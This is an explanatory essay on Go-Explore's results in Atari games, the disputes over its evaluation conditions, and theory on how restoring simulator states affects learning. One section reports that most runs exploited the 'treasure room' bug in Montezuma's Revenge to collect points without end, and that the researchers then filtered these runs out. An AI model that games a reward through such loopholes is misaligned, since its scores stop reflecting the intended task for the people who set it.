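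On Pitfall, the backward algorithm failed on full-length recordings worth about 70,000 points, so the researchers had to shorten them. They suspected a different cause for this failure, which was that the network sees only the screen and doesn't know which rooms came before when the algorithm starts it in the middle of a game.

### The treasure room bug

Joe normally stays in the treasure room briefly and then moves on to the next level. Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that keeps him there indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each continue to appear. This is a little-known bug in the original game called the "treasure room curse". Of the 57 runs without domain knowledge that completed the first level, 51 had a best recording that exploited the bug.

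Ecoffet and colleagues removed these recordings before robustification so that the bug would not inflate their scores. Their filter discarded every recording that ended on a lower level than the highest one in the archive. This works because Joe can never reach the next level once the bug has trapped him. The filter uses the level number, which this version's exploration did not have, so the final score without domain knowledge still relied on a small amount of domain knowledge to select the demonstrations. The version with domain knowledge needed no filter, because it chose cells on the highest level more often and scored more by completing levels than by staying in one treasure room.

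Joe collects every gem with moves that a human player could make, so exploiting the bug is different from tampering with the score. Removing the bug made the demonstrations more representative of the game its designers intended and probably lowered the published scores.

### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

The team published five pairs of average scores for policies trained this way. In every case, the program explored without randomness and restored states in both phases of training, and the policy played its test games from the normal start without access to the emulator. The kinds of randomness in robustification and in the test varied.

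| Publication | Randomness in robustification | Randomness in test | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, 26 November 2018 | No-ops | No-ops | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Note added on 3 December 2018 | No-ops | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Note added on 12 December 2018 | Sticky actions | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, January 2019 | Both | Both | 43,763 | 666,474 |
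| *First return, then explore*, 2020 preprint of the 2021 *Nature* paper | Sticky actions | Both | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

The note of 3 December gives its two scores in the opposite order, with 19,540 for the networks trained with domain knowledge. This is almost certainly a mistake, because those networks scored far higher in every other test.

The first two rows show the same networks under different tests. Sticky actions reduced the average score by 45% without domain knowledge and by 85% with it, so the November networks had relied heavily on exact timing after the first few seconds. When Lehman and colleagues included sticky actions in robustification, the score without domain knowledge almost returned to its earlier level, and the score with it recovered to 60% of its earlier level. The best earlier learning method averaged about 11,500 points and human experts 34,900. Critics of Go-Explore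 objected to the comparison with earlier methods because most of those methods also had to handle randomness throughout training.

In January 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues guarded against lucky results by testing 10 to 50 saved versions of each network, retesting the best one, and reporting only the second score. Each test included at least five games for each of the 31 possible numbers of no-ops. Each average in that row still comes from only five networks. The 95% confidence interval is 36,718 to 50,196 without domain knowledge, and 461,016 to 915,557 with it.

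The scores with domain knowledge are less certain because all levels after the third are nearly identical. Go-Explore's demonstrations stopped at the end of level 3 and scored at most 51,900 points, less than Salimans and Chen's human demonstration. But the human demonstration did not complete level 3, so a policy trained on it never learned everything it needed to continue. Go-Explore's policies could repeat what they had learned, and completed 49.7 levels on average. Their scores therefore depend mainly on how long they survive, and small differences in reliability lead to large differences in points.

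The scores also depend on the time limit. OpenAI's Gym stops a game after 400,000 frames, almost two hours of play, and many games ended there with Joe still alive. Without the limit, one policy played for 28.7 hours of game time, completed 1,441 levels and scored 18,003,200 points. The human world record was 1,219,200. This was the best single game under relaxed conditions, so it is not comparable with the averages in the table.

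The highest average in the table required a correction to the ALE. When the score in Montezuma's Revenge passes one million, the counter restarts from zero, and the ALE counts this as a loss of a million points. *First return, then explore* fixed this error so that a policy could learn to score more than a million and receive credit for it. The fix changes the learner's reward but not the gameplay, and no earlier method had scored high enough for it to matter. A second error in the ALE prevents Joe from reaching the next level when he is on his last life. It mainly affected the version of Go-Explore that uses a learned policy to return to cells. For that version, the team ended each episode at Joe's first death instead of fixing the software.

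## Had Go-Explore solved Montezuma's Revenge?

Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge if the task was to produce a program that plays the game well, but not if it was to learn the game under the conditions that rival methods faced. The November 2018 announcement did not distinguish between these tasks, and much of the dispute that followed was about which one the benchmark was meant to test.

"Solved" also had more than one meaning. Lehman and colleagues meant that the trained networks reliably completed the game's three distinct levels, after which the levels are nearly identical. Only the version with domain knowledge did this. The version without it learned only from recordings of the first level. *First return, then explore* used a less demanding definition, counting a game as solved once a program beat the average human score, which is 4,753 for Montezuma's Revenge.

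By that later definition, Random Network Distillation (RND) had solved the game before Go-Explore. RND, published in October 2018, averaged 11,347 points and completed the first level in one of its ten runs. It uses intrinsic motivation, which means that the agent receives a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Lehman and colleagues used RND as the baseline for Go-Explore, and most of the objections concern differences between the two methods' conditions.

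### The test had no sticky actions

On the day of the announcement, the reinforcement learning researcher Alex Irpan published a blog post that addressed the objections one at a time. He considered the use of domain knowledge a minor presentation issue, since the version without it had also beaten RND. He was more critical of the test, because RND was tested with sticky actions and Go-Explore's networks only with random no-ops, so the two averages came from tests of different difficulty.

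Irpan expected this to be easy to fix by retraining the networks with sticky actions and reporting new scores. In their note of 3 December, Lehman and colleagues replied that no-ops had been the usual test since at least 2015 and that they had not known of a shift away from them. They agreed that sticky actions made the test much more random. Their existing networks without domain knowledge still beat RND when tested with sticky actions, and the retrained networks of 12 December scored about three times as high as RND.

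Irpan's objection was therefore correct when made, and Lehman and colleagues answered it 16 days after the announcement. Their answer lowered the headline figure for the version with domain knowledge but did not change how the methods ranked.

### Training used a deterministic game and restored states

Irpan cared more about the training conditions. Go-Explore's exploration phase needed either a deterministic game or the ability to restore states, and the backward algorithm in the robustification phase also restored states. He wrote that this put "a large asterisk" on any comparison with a method that never used such access.

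New scores could not settle this point. Lehman and colleagues had added sticky actions to robustification, but the networks still learned from recordings of a game without randomness. In the note of 3 December, they accepted that they had not tested Go-Explore on a version of the benchmark that requires randomness during training, and that RND had the best result on that version. Two months after the announcement, Ecoffet and colleagues stated that all their results and claims were for the version that requires randomness only during testing.

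This objection succeeded. The developers kept the word "solved" but restricted it to a version of the benchmark that they had to define afterwards.

### The baseline had neither advantage

If the training conditions differed, the ratio between Go-Explore's score and RND's is hard to interpret. One defense of the comparison is that a method that learns under randomness can also run in a deterministic game. On this argument, RND's average was a reasonable estimate of the best that an available general-purpose method could do, with or without a deterministic version. The general-purpose planners that Bellemare and colleagues and Lipovetzky and colleagues had tested in the emulator had all done much worse. Salimans and Chen had reached 74,500 points with access similar to Go-Explore's, but their program had learned from a human's game.

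This defence works for a claim about results, since Go-Explore was the best choice in December 2018 for training a network to play Montezuma's Revenge without a human demonstration. But it doesn't support a claim about exploration methods, because nobody had given RND the same access. A researcher could, for example, have let RND start its episodes from saved states at the edge of the territory it had explored. Without such an experiment, we can't tell how much of the gap between 11,347 and 33,836 came from better exploration and how much from easier training conditions.

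### The method is search followed by imitation

Another objection is that Go-Explore is not reinforcement learning, because it searches in the emulator and then trains a network to imitate the result. "Search" is an accurate description of the exploration phase, and the team later said much the same. The *Nature* version of *First return, then explore* compares the archive to a planner's frontier, the set of states from which a search can continue, and describes the method as "porting the principles of planning algorithms" to problems where no known planner works.

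The word "imitation" describes the second phase less well. Guo and colleagues trained their network to copy a planner's actions, but Go-Explore's network is rewarded only for scoring points and can depart from its recordings.

Calling the method a search changes which earlier programs it should be compared with, but does not refute the claim that the finished network can play. Among general-purpose programs that search in a deterministic emulator, Go-Explore was a large advance. Its recordings without domain knowledge averaged 57,439 points, while the best planner that Lipovetzky and colleagues tested averaged 540. Computing budgets and time limits differed, but hardly enough to explain a hundredfold gap. However, the announcement introduced the game as a grand challenge in deep reinforcement learning and compared Go-Explore with learning algorithms, so the training conditions mattered.

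### The argument for two benchmarks

Lehman and colleagues did more than concede the point about training. They argued that the conditions they had used were the right ones for many practical purposes, and Ecoffet and colleagues set out the argument at greater length. It runs as follows:

1. Most applications of reinforcement learning will train in a simulator for the foreseeable future, because current algorithms take unsafe actions and need enormous amounts of experience.
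2. Developers can make simulators deterministic, and can save and restore their states.
3. In many applications, only the finished policy has to handle randomness. People who need a robot to find survivors after a disaster have no reason to care whether it first learned in a deterministic simulator.
4. For these applications, a program may therefore explore without randomness and become robust later.
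5. In other cases there is no usable simulator, or the aim is to study how animals learn, and the algorithm has to handle randomness while it learns.
6. Atari games stand in for problems of both kinds, so researchers need one version of the benchmark with randomness in the test only, and another with randomness in training as well.

Irpan doubted the first two premises, that physics simulators are deterministic enough for the argument and that policies trained in them transfer easily to real robots. He also doubted that the approach would improve much on standard control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines.

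*First return, then explore* later addressed part of this by applying Go-Explore to a simulated robot arm with nine joints. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO alone found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore restored states in the physics simulator, explored for 20 million frames per run, and then trained a policy from the recorded trajectories. In 198 of 200 runs, the policy reached a success rate above 98.5%. Relying on determinism and restoring states therefore worked in at least one realistic physics simulator. The experiment did not involve a physical robot, so Irpan's doubt about transfer remained.

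The third premise is hard to dispute, but the fourth follows from it only if a solution found without randomness is a useful starting point for one that works with randomness. The *Nature* version of *First return, then explore* states this condition when it says that a recording helps as long as a close approximation to it still earns a high score. Two examples, one from each side of the dispute, show when the condition fails.

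### Archery and poker

Irpan's example is an archery range with two targets. One has a tiny bullseye worth 100 points, and the other has a wide bullseye worth 50. In still air a program can hit either one every time, so it should aim at the tiny one, but in strong, unpredictable wind it should aim at the wide one. For example, if the wind leaves a 5% chance of hitting the tiny bullseye and an 80% chance of hitting the wide one, aiming at the tiny one earns 5 points on average and aiming at the wide one earns 40.

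Go-Explore's exploration phase runs without randomness and keeps the highest-scoring recording, which may follow a route that rarely works once randomness is added. The robustification phase restores the randomness, and its backward algorithm moves the starting point earlier in the recording only when at least 10% of attempts match the recording's score. If the recorded route succeeds less often than that and safer routes always score lower, the starting point stops moving.

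The network does not have to copy the recording, so it could still discover the wide target from wherever it starts. This would probably be enough on an archery range, where the wide target is easy to find. It would not be enough in a game where the safer reward lies hundreds of precise actions away, because finding such rewards was the purpose of the exploration phase.

The Atari results suggest that the problem is real but usually mild. *First return, then explore* reports scores before and after robustification for 11 difficult games. The robustified networks scored more than the average recording in seven games, including Montezuma's Revenge, and equalled it in Freeway. They scored less in Gravitar (7,588 against 13,385), Venture (2,281 against 3,074) and Solaris (19,671 against 20,306). Some recordings in those three games may have depended on luck that sticky actions remove, although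 a network can also fall short because training is difficult. The comparison slightly favors robustification because each network learned from ten recordings and could follow the best of them.

Ecoffet and colleagues' other example, the poker hand with two aces, illustrates a limit of Go-Explore versions that use a policy to return to earlier states. An agent cannot learn to get back to such a hand by playing well, and they left the problem for future work.

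The example also counts against the fourth step of their argument. Fixing a poker simulator's random seed makes it deterministic, so the same cards come every time. The exploration phase would soon find a recording in which the player folds every losing hand and bets heavily on every winning one. That recording is useless after a new shuffle, because its bets depended on cards that a player cannot see. The first three premises hold for poker, yet exploring without randomness still produces nothing worth making robust.

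Archery is less hopeless than poker because one fixed plan, aiming at the wide target, works well in any wind. The exploration phase could keep that plan if it could measure its reliability. *First return, then explore* suggests running the exploration phase many times with different random seeds, treating recordings that pass through the same cells as one solution, and preferring solutions that succeed often. The team did not test this.

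Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions is an easier case than either example. Sticky actions mostly delay a move by a frame or two, and a route that is good without delays is usually still good with them. This is why the two-phase method worked so well on the game, and why its success there is weak evidence that it would work on problems where chance matters more.

### Any means, or only some

The two-phase method may suit some practical problems, but that doesn't settle whether a benchmark should reward it. Irpan placed benchmarks along a spectrum. At one end are chess, Go and self-driving cars, which most people regard as solved once a program reaches human level, even if it relies on special features of the problem. At the other end are small control exercises such as MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. Engineers who know the equations can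 solve these at once, but researchers use them to test whether a general learning method can manage without the equations.

Irpan placed most reinforcement learning benchmarks near MountainCar. Researchers deliberately withhold information from the algorithm so that methods that succeed will also work in future environments where that information does not exist. A method that needs a deterministic game or saved states cannot be used in some of those environments. He concluded that Go-Explore had solved a different benchmark from the one he had wanted to see solved.

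He raised chess as the obvious counterexample to his own argument. Many people were disappointed when carefully designed search programs won at chess, rather than anything they recognised as intelligence, but the victories were still real. He answered that the benchmark was at fault. In his view, Montezuma's Revenge should be a simple problem, and it is interesting mainly because of other problems that resemble it.

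The history of the game supports only part of this. If Montezuma's Revenge were like MountainCar, access to the emulator should have made it trivial, yet UCT scored zero even with a perfect model of the game. Access to the simulator helped a lot but didn't solve the game by itself. The published record does support Irpan on the purpose of the benchmark. Machado and colleagues described the ALE as a test of general competence, in which an agent should do well in as many games as possible without information specific to any of them. Unlike a self-driving car, a program that plays Montezuma's Revenge is not useful in itself.

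This also weakens the case for two benchmarks. A version of the Atari games with randomness only in testing may well be useful, and Lehman and colleagues give a good reason to add it as a second benchmark. But the 2017 protocol had already proposed a stricter version, with sticky actions in both training and evaluation, when they wrote that few people had considered the question. Their argument doesn't justify crediting Go-Explore with success on the stricter version.

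### Community standards and Agent57

By 2020 the Go-Explore team had become stricter about how algorithms were tested. *First return, then explore* calls evaluation with no-ops "now deprecated" and excludes algorithms tested only this way from its list of the best earlier results. This rule would have excluded the results the team itself announced in November 2018.

The rule mattered most for Agent57, a DeepMind learning algorithm published shortly before the preprint of *First return, then explore*. Agent57 combines two novelty bonuses, one within an episode and one across episodes, and learns which balance between bonus and game score earns the most points. It was the first algorithm to beat the average human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. The Go-Explore team claimed the same milestone for the games they considered, and noted in both versions of their paper that Agent57 had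 reached it under easier, mostly deterministic conditions that did not meet "community-defined standards" for evaluation.

The standards are those of Machado and colleagues. The remark is correct with the qualifier "for evaluation", since Agent57 was evaluated without sticky actions. The qualifier matters because the protocol also asked for sticky actions in training, and two-phase Go-Explore did not use them in its exploration phase, as the list of settings in *First return, then explore* notes. The team held Agent57 to the evaluation requirement, which Go-Explore met, but did not apply the training requirement, which Go-Explore broke.

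Lehman and colleagues had used the same reasoning in December 2018, when readers told them about two papers that reported scores above zero on Pitfall, contrary to a claim in the announcement. They kept the claim because, as far as they knew, both results came from a fully deterministic game. Go-Explore was trained without randomness but tested with it, and they argued that randomness was necessary only in testing.

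It was still reasonable not to rank Agent57 and Go-Explore together. Agent57 was tested without sticky actions, which had sharply lowered the scores of Go-Explore's first networks, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The Go-Explore team also published the numbers side by side in a supplement. Go-Explore without domain knowledge, tested with sticky actions and no-ops, was ahead in 7 of 11 games, including Montezuma's Revenge (43,791 against 9,352). Agent57 was ahead in Pitfall (18,756 against 6,954), Solaris, Gravitar and Venture. Because Go-Explore faced the harder test, its lead in the seven games is more impressive as evidence of how well the trained agents play.

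The supplement also compares the amount of training, and the result depends on whether skipped frames are counted. Go-Explore used 30 billion frames for most games, not counting those it skipped by restoring states, and Agent57 used 100 billion. The team argued for leaving out the skipped frames because almost anyone who applied Go-Explore in practice would have a simulator that can save its state. About 20 billion of the 30 billion frames came from exploration. If replaying actions instead of restoring states had multiplied these by roughly 50, as Ecoffet and colleagues calculated for the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in their earlier version, the total would have been around a trillion frames, or ten times Agent57's. This estimate is rough, but it is large enough to reverse the comparison.

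### Going back by playing

In 2018, Irpan expected that a solution with sticky actions throughout training would need a different kind of algorithm. He wrote that one which also had no control over the starting state would be "worth paying attention to". *First return, then explore* includes an experiment, called policy-based Go-Explore, that meets both conditions.

Policy-based Go-Explore still keeps an archive of cells and returns to a cell before exploring, but it never loads a saved state. Every episode begins at the normal start of the game, with sticky actions on. The program chooses a cell from the archive, and a neural network has to reach it by playing the game. The network is a goal-conditioned policy, so it receives a destination as well as the screen. The paper's notation for this policy is π(*a* | *s*, *g*), the probability of action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *g*.

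Distant goals are hard to learn to reach, so the program gives the network intermediate ones. The archive stores the sequence of cells that led to each destination, and the network's goal is the next cell in that sequence. The network receives a reward of 1 for reaching this cell or any of the nine that follow it, and 3 for reaching the final cell. It also receives the game's own rewards, limited to between −2 and 2.

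An agent on such a journey needs to be consistent, but it must also try something new if it is stuck. The team argues that earlier algorithms handled this badly because they mixed random actions into the whole episode, so that an agent on a long route was likely to make a fatal mistake before it reached the place worth exploring. They call this derailment. Restoring a state removes the problem completely, since there is no journey. Policy-based Go-Explore reduces it by adding randomness only when progress stops. It divides the network's scores for the possible actions by

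*e* = 1 + (0.01 × max(0, *t* − *T*))²

before converting them to probabilities. Here *t* is the number of steps since the agent last reached a goal, and *T* is the number of steps that the recorded journey took over the same stage. As long as the agent keeps pace with the recording, *e* is 1 and nothing changes. If it is 100 steps late, *e* is 2, and an action that the network preferred to another by nine to one is now ahead by only three to one. At 200 steps late, *e* is 5 and the ratio is about 1.6 to one. The program ends the episode if the agent makes no progress for another 1,000 steps after the randomness begins to rise.

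When the agent arrives, it explores with equal probability either by taking random actions, as in the original method, or by using the network to pursue a new series of goals. Each new goal is a cell from the archive 67.5% of the time, any neighbouring cell 22.5% of the time, and a neighbouring cell not yet reached 10% of the time. The program picks another goal when the agent reaches the current one or after 100 steps.

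The network learns by PPO from 240 games played in parallel. Another 16 processes replay trajectories from the archive and make actions more likely where they led to more reward than the network predicted. This method, called self-imitation learning, helps because the first success at a difficult obstacle is usually a rare accident. The system ran on 16 machines, each with 11 processors and one graphics card.

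Policy-based Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion, in tests with both sticky actions and no-ops. The scores were still rising when training stopped. Early in training, the network's goal-directed exploration found no more new cells than random actions did, but by the end it had found about four times as many in both games.

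The team concluded that Go-Explore's performance did not come merely from restoring states. The experiment supports this, because it showed that remembering cells and returning to them works even for a program that cannot load a saved game. It also partly confirms Irpan's prediction, because the team had to replace the method of returning, improve exploration, and drop the separate robustification phase.

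The version that restored simulator states still scored much higher. With domain knowledge, this two-phase version averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 on Pitfall, about 18 times and 5 times the policy-based version's averages. The ratio for Montezuma's Revenge overstates the advantage of restoring. The two-phase version used around 20 billion frames per policy, and its games continued until Joe had lost all his lives, while the policy-based version's games ended at his first death to avoid a software error.

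### What domain knowledge still contributed

Policy-based Go-Explore removed the dependence on restored states, but the team tested it only with domain knowledge, and it relied on that knowledge more than the two-phase version did. In the two-phase version, facts such as Joe's position and room guided exploration, but the finished network played from the screen alone. The policy-based network receives its goals as cells defined by these facts. The team measured its score by having it return to the highest-scoring cell in the archive, so the program had to track Joe's current cell during the test as well, in order to supply the next goal.

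Domain knowledge alone does not explain the score. The *Nature* version of *First return, then explore* cites an earlier algorithm that had the same description of the game and used it to give a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells. That algorithm averaged 12,240 points, an eighth of the policy-based result. The two programs may have had different amounts of training, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the archive and returning before exploring account for most of it.

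In 2019, another team had independently published a similar method, Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL). It also keeps an archive based on domain knowledge and trains a network to follow recorded routes, but it explores only with random actions once it arrives. DTSIL does not restore states, but its developers trained and tested it without sticky actions, so it had a deterministic game without saved states, whereas the 2018 dispute had combined the two advantages. After 3.2 billion frames, policy-based Go-Explore was ahead of DTSIL by roughly 18,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 on Pitfall, even though it played with sticky actions, which make the games harder. The Go-Explore team reports that removing sticky actions made the problem much simpler in their early trials.

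The table sets out the conditions behind the main scores on Montezuma's Revenge.

| Method | Restored states in training | Sticky actions throughout training | Sticky actions in test | Domain knowledge | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | Yes | Yes | No | 11,347 |
| Agent57 | No | No | No | No | 9,352 |
| Two-phase Go-Explore | Yes | No | Yes | No | 43,791 |
| Two-phase Go-Explore | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 |
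| Policy-based Go-Explore | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 97,728 |

No version of Go-Explore in the table played under the same conditions as RND. The highest average that the team listed for an earlier algorithm tested with sticky actions, when *Nature* published the paper in February 2021, was 11,618, which is 271 points above RND. A direct comparison would require running policy-based Go-Explore without domain knowledge, using goals that the program derives from the screen on its own. The team suggested learned cells as a direction for later work.

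## How much easier does restoring states make a problem?

Restoring states can shorten a search from a million attempts to a few dozen actions. But in a deterministic environment, a program can get most of that gain without a save function, by replaying its earlier actions from the start. In random environments, theorists have proved that restoring alone can make an exponential difference, but only for some kinds of learners.

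### A corridor of ten steps

Suppose an agent has to walk ten steps down a corridor to reach a reward. At each step, one of its four actions takes it forward and the other three end the episode. The environment is deterministic, and the agent doesn't know in advance which action is right at any step.

If the agent picks actions at random and always starts at the entrance, an episode succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰. The first success therefore takes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes on average. Most of these end after one or two actions, so the total is about 1.4 million actions.

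A program that can restore states saves the furthest state it has reached, tries a random action from there, and reloads that state if the episode ends. Each step takes four tries on average, so the whole corridor takes about 40 actions.

With replay, the program has to repeat the actions it already knows before each new try. After *k* known steps, a try costs *k* + 1 actions, and the program needs four tries on average. The total is 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 actions. (If the program carries on after a successful try instead of starting over, the average is 175.)

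For a corridor of *N* steps with *A* possible actions at each step, random play needs *A*ᴺ episodes, replay needs *A* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2 actions, and restoring needs *A* × *N* actions. With 20 steps and four possible actions, random play needs 1.1 trillion episodes, replay needs 840 actions, and restoring needs 80.

The exponential part of the gap therefore disappears once the program records which actions worked, which doesn't require a save function. Restoring then saves a further factor of (*N* + 1)/2, which is 5.5 in the ten-step corridor. This factor grows with the length of the route, so a figure like the 45-fold saving in Go-Explore's announcement is not surprising.

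### Changing the corridor

The size of the gap depends on what a wrong action does. If it leaves the agent where it is, random play also needs only 40 actions, and restoring saves nothing. If it moves the agent back, the gap is large again. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a row of *n* states in which two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. Random play takes an average of 3(2ⁿ − *n* − 1) steps to get from the left end to the goal at the right end, or on the order of 10¹⁵ steps for 50 states. A program that restored the rightmost state it had reached would need about 150 steps, averaging three tries for each of the 49 moves.

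Intermediate rewards narrow the gap. If every forward step in the corridor earned a point, an ideal learner could find the right first action in about four episodes, then the right second action, and so on, using roughly as many actions as replay does.

Restoring also helps much less if the agent can't tell whether it is making progress. Suppose every episode lasts ten steps whatever the agent does, and the agent is rewarded at the end only if all ten actions were right. The 4¹⁰ possible sequences then look alike until the last step. By restoring states, a program can avoid repeating the beginnings that sequences share and try them all in about 1.4 million actions instead of 10.5 million. That is 7.5 times fewer, but the number of actions still grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

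Randomness makes a save function more useful, because replay becomes unreliable. Suppose that in the original corridor even the right action ends the episode one time in four. A program that restores states then takes about 53 actions to reach the reward, and one that replays actions takes about 900. But the program that restores states can reach the reward without having found a reliable way to get there, since even the best possible policy, playing from the entrance, reaches it in only 5.6% of episodes (0.75¹⁰).

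### Access models

Theorists study these gaps by fixing the operations a learner may use and counting the samples it needs. In the usual setting, an episode lasts *H* steps. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and has one of these kinds of access:

- **Episodes only** (also "online" access): the environment draws a starting state from its normal starting distribution. The learner chooses a policy, runs it for *H* steps, and observes the states, actions and rewards.
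- **Local access:** the learner can also start from any state that it has observed before.
- **Generative model:** the learner names any state *s* and action *a*, and receives a reward and a next state drawn from *p*(· | *s*, *a*).

Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* that a generative model is often hard to provide. A program that picks arbitrary positions for a robot arm and the objects around it will often put one object inside another, which is physically impossible. Local access needs only a function that saves visited states so that the simulator can return to them.

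Theorists usually call learning efficient if the number of samples needed grows polynomially with quantities such as the episode length *H* and does not depend on the number of states. If the number of samples grows exponentially, as 2ᴴ does, doubling *H* squares it.

In a deterministic environment with one starting state, local access cannot be exponentially better than episodes only. A program that can't restore a state can return to it by replaying at most *H* actions, so it needs at most *H* times as many actions. Any exponential gap between the two has to come from randomness. This is why, in its deterministic game, the save function only made Go-Explore faster.

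The definitions do not specify whether the trained policy still needs the simulator. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) call a policy non-executable if it has to query the simulator before choosing an action. Some information is enough for choosing actions only if the agent has a simulator. For example, an agent that knows how good every state is can choose an action by trying each one in the simulator and seeing where it leads. Without the simulator, it also has to know which action leads to a good state.

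### Planning and restart distributions

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) proves that an agent with a generative model can act almost optimally however many states there are. Before each move, the algorithm samples each of the *k* actions *C* times from the current state, then repeats this from every resulting state to depth *H*. It then works backwards from the end of this tree, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the best action at each state. The theorem assumes only that rewards are bounded and discounted by a factor γ per step.

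The running time is of the order of (*kC*)ᴴ, which is exponential in the depth but does not depend on the number of states. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the theorem's formulas give a tree 101 levels deep and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ samples for one decision. The theorem shows that a huge number of states is not an obstacle in principle, but it doesn't give a practical way to play.

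The algorithm queries the simulator only from the current state and states the simulator has already returned, so local access is enough. It uses that access at test time, and its policy is non-executable.

Kakade and Langford studied a different operation, the restart distribution μ. The learner can begin from states drawn from μ, a fixed distribution of the researcher's choosing, as well as from the normal start. Their algorithm repeatedly finds a policy that improves on the current one, on average over the states visited in training, and mixes a small share of it into the current policy. Suppose that when the algorithm stops, no policy could improve this average by more than ε. The final policy's loss, compared with an optimal policy from the normal start, is then at most:

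(ε / (1 − γ)²) × max over *s* of *d*\*(*s*) / μ(*s*)

Here *d*\*(*s*) is the share of time that the optimal policy spends in state *s*, with later steps counting for less, and μ(*s*) is the probability of restarting there. The last factor is large if training rarely starts in states that the optimal policy visits often. If the optimal policy divides its time equally among ten states, and restarts are spread evenly over a million states, the factor is 100,000.

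Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of the states that an optimal policy tends to visit. Salimans and Chen's recording of a human game supplied that kind of knowledge. Restoring states from a demonstration therefore gives a learner both access to the simulator and information about where to go. A program that restores only states it has reached itself has to discover where to go.

### An exponential gap

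The clearest separation between the access models arises when the learner has *d* numerical features for each state and action, and the value of an action under optimal play is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. In each state, the best action is also better than the next best by at least a fixed margin.

A learner with a generative model can solve every such problem using a polynomial number of samples. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proved that with episodes only, some of these problems take a number of samples exponential in the smaller of *d* and *H*. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) then showed that the number is polynomial again if the learner can go back to states it visited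 earlier in the episode, which the paper compares to using save files in video games.

The hard problem that Wang and colleagues constructed resembles the corridor. It has exponentially many actions, one of which is the best. A learner can find out which one only by choosing it or by reaching the last step. Whatever the learner does, it falls into a dead end with probability at least 1/2 at each step. In a 50-step version, fewer than one episode in 500 trillion would reach the last step.

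A program that restores the last surviving state needs at most about six tries per step, or around 300 in all. At the last step, it can try *d* suitably chosen actions from the same saved state. The rewards give it *d* equations, which it can solve for the secret action.

Wang and colleagues' result doesn't apply directly to Atari games, which have 18 actions and are nearly all deterministic. They note that in deterministic environments, an earlier algorithm learns efficiently from episodes alone, even without the margin between actions. They also say that in problems small enough for a learner to keep a separate record for every state, the best known guarantees are almost the same with and without a generative model.

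Yin and colleagues made the stronger assumption that every policy's values, not just the optimal policy's, are weighted sums of known features. They proved that local access is then enough to learn a near-optimal policy with a polynomial number of queries. Their algorithms keep a core set of state-action pairs and play out many continuations from each. When a continuation reaches a pair whose value is too uncertain, the algorithm adds that pair to the core set and starts again. The core set is similar to Go-Explore's archive, except that Go-Explore adds an entry when it reaches a new small picture, not when a value is statistically uncertain. The finished policy runs without the simulator. Yin and colleagues did not prove that episodes alone would be insufficient under their assumption.

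### Larger classes of value functions

Modern agents use neural networks, whose values are not weighted sums of fixed features. Mhammedi and colleagues proved a result that covers them. Their algorithm SimGolf starts with a set of candidate value functions, *Q*, and the theorem assumes that the optimal one is among them. It also assumes low coverability, which means that one fixed distribution over states and actions comes close to covering whatever any policy would visit. The learner doesn't have to know that distribution. *C* is the largest factor by which any policy's visits exceed it. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of episodes that SimGolf needs is:

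*H*⁵ *C*² log|*Q*| / ε⁴

Here ε is the permitted loss. Doubling the episode length multiplies this bound by 32, and halving ε multiplies it by 16.

SimGolf restores states to distinguish errors in its value estimates from randomness in the outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its correct value is 5. If the learner compares that value with the result of a single try, the squared error is always 25, even though the estimate is correct. If it returns to the same state 100 times and compares the estimate with the average result, the expected squared error falls to 0.25. In an environment with a huge number of states, a learner that can only run episodes from the start may never see the same state twice, and earlier algorithms needed stronger assumptions about the value functions to get around this.

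SimGolf has to search over all the value functions that remain plausible, which takes too much computation for large networks. Mhammedi and colleagues give a second algorithm that needs less computation but stronger assumptions. They proved that restoring states is enough for efficient learning under SimGolf's assumptions, but they only conjecture that a learner with episodes alone could not do as well.

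### Where restoring does not help

A learner may have no candidate value functions, only a set of policies to choose the best from. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in this case neither local access nor a generative model makes learning efficient, even if coverability is low and the best policy is in the set.

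A learner can use a value function to estimate how promising a state is and decide whether to return to it. A policy only specifies what to do next, so a learner with only policies has no such estimate, like the agent in the ten-step puzzle where every sequence looks alike until the end.

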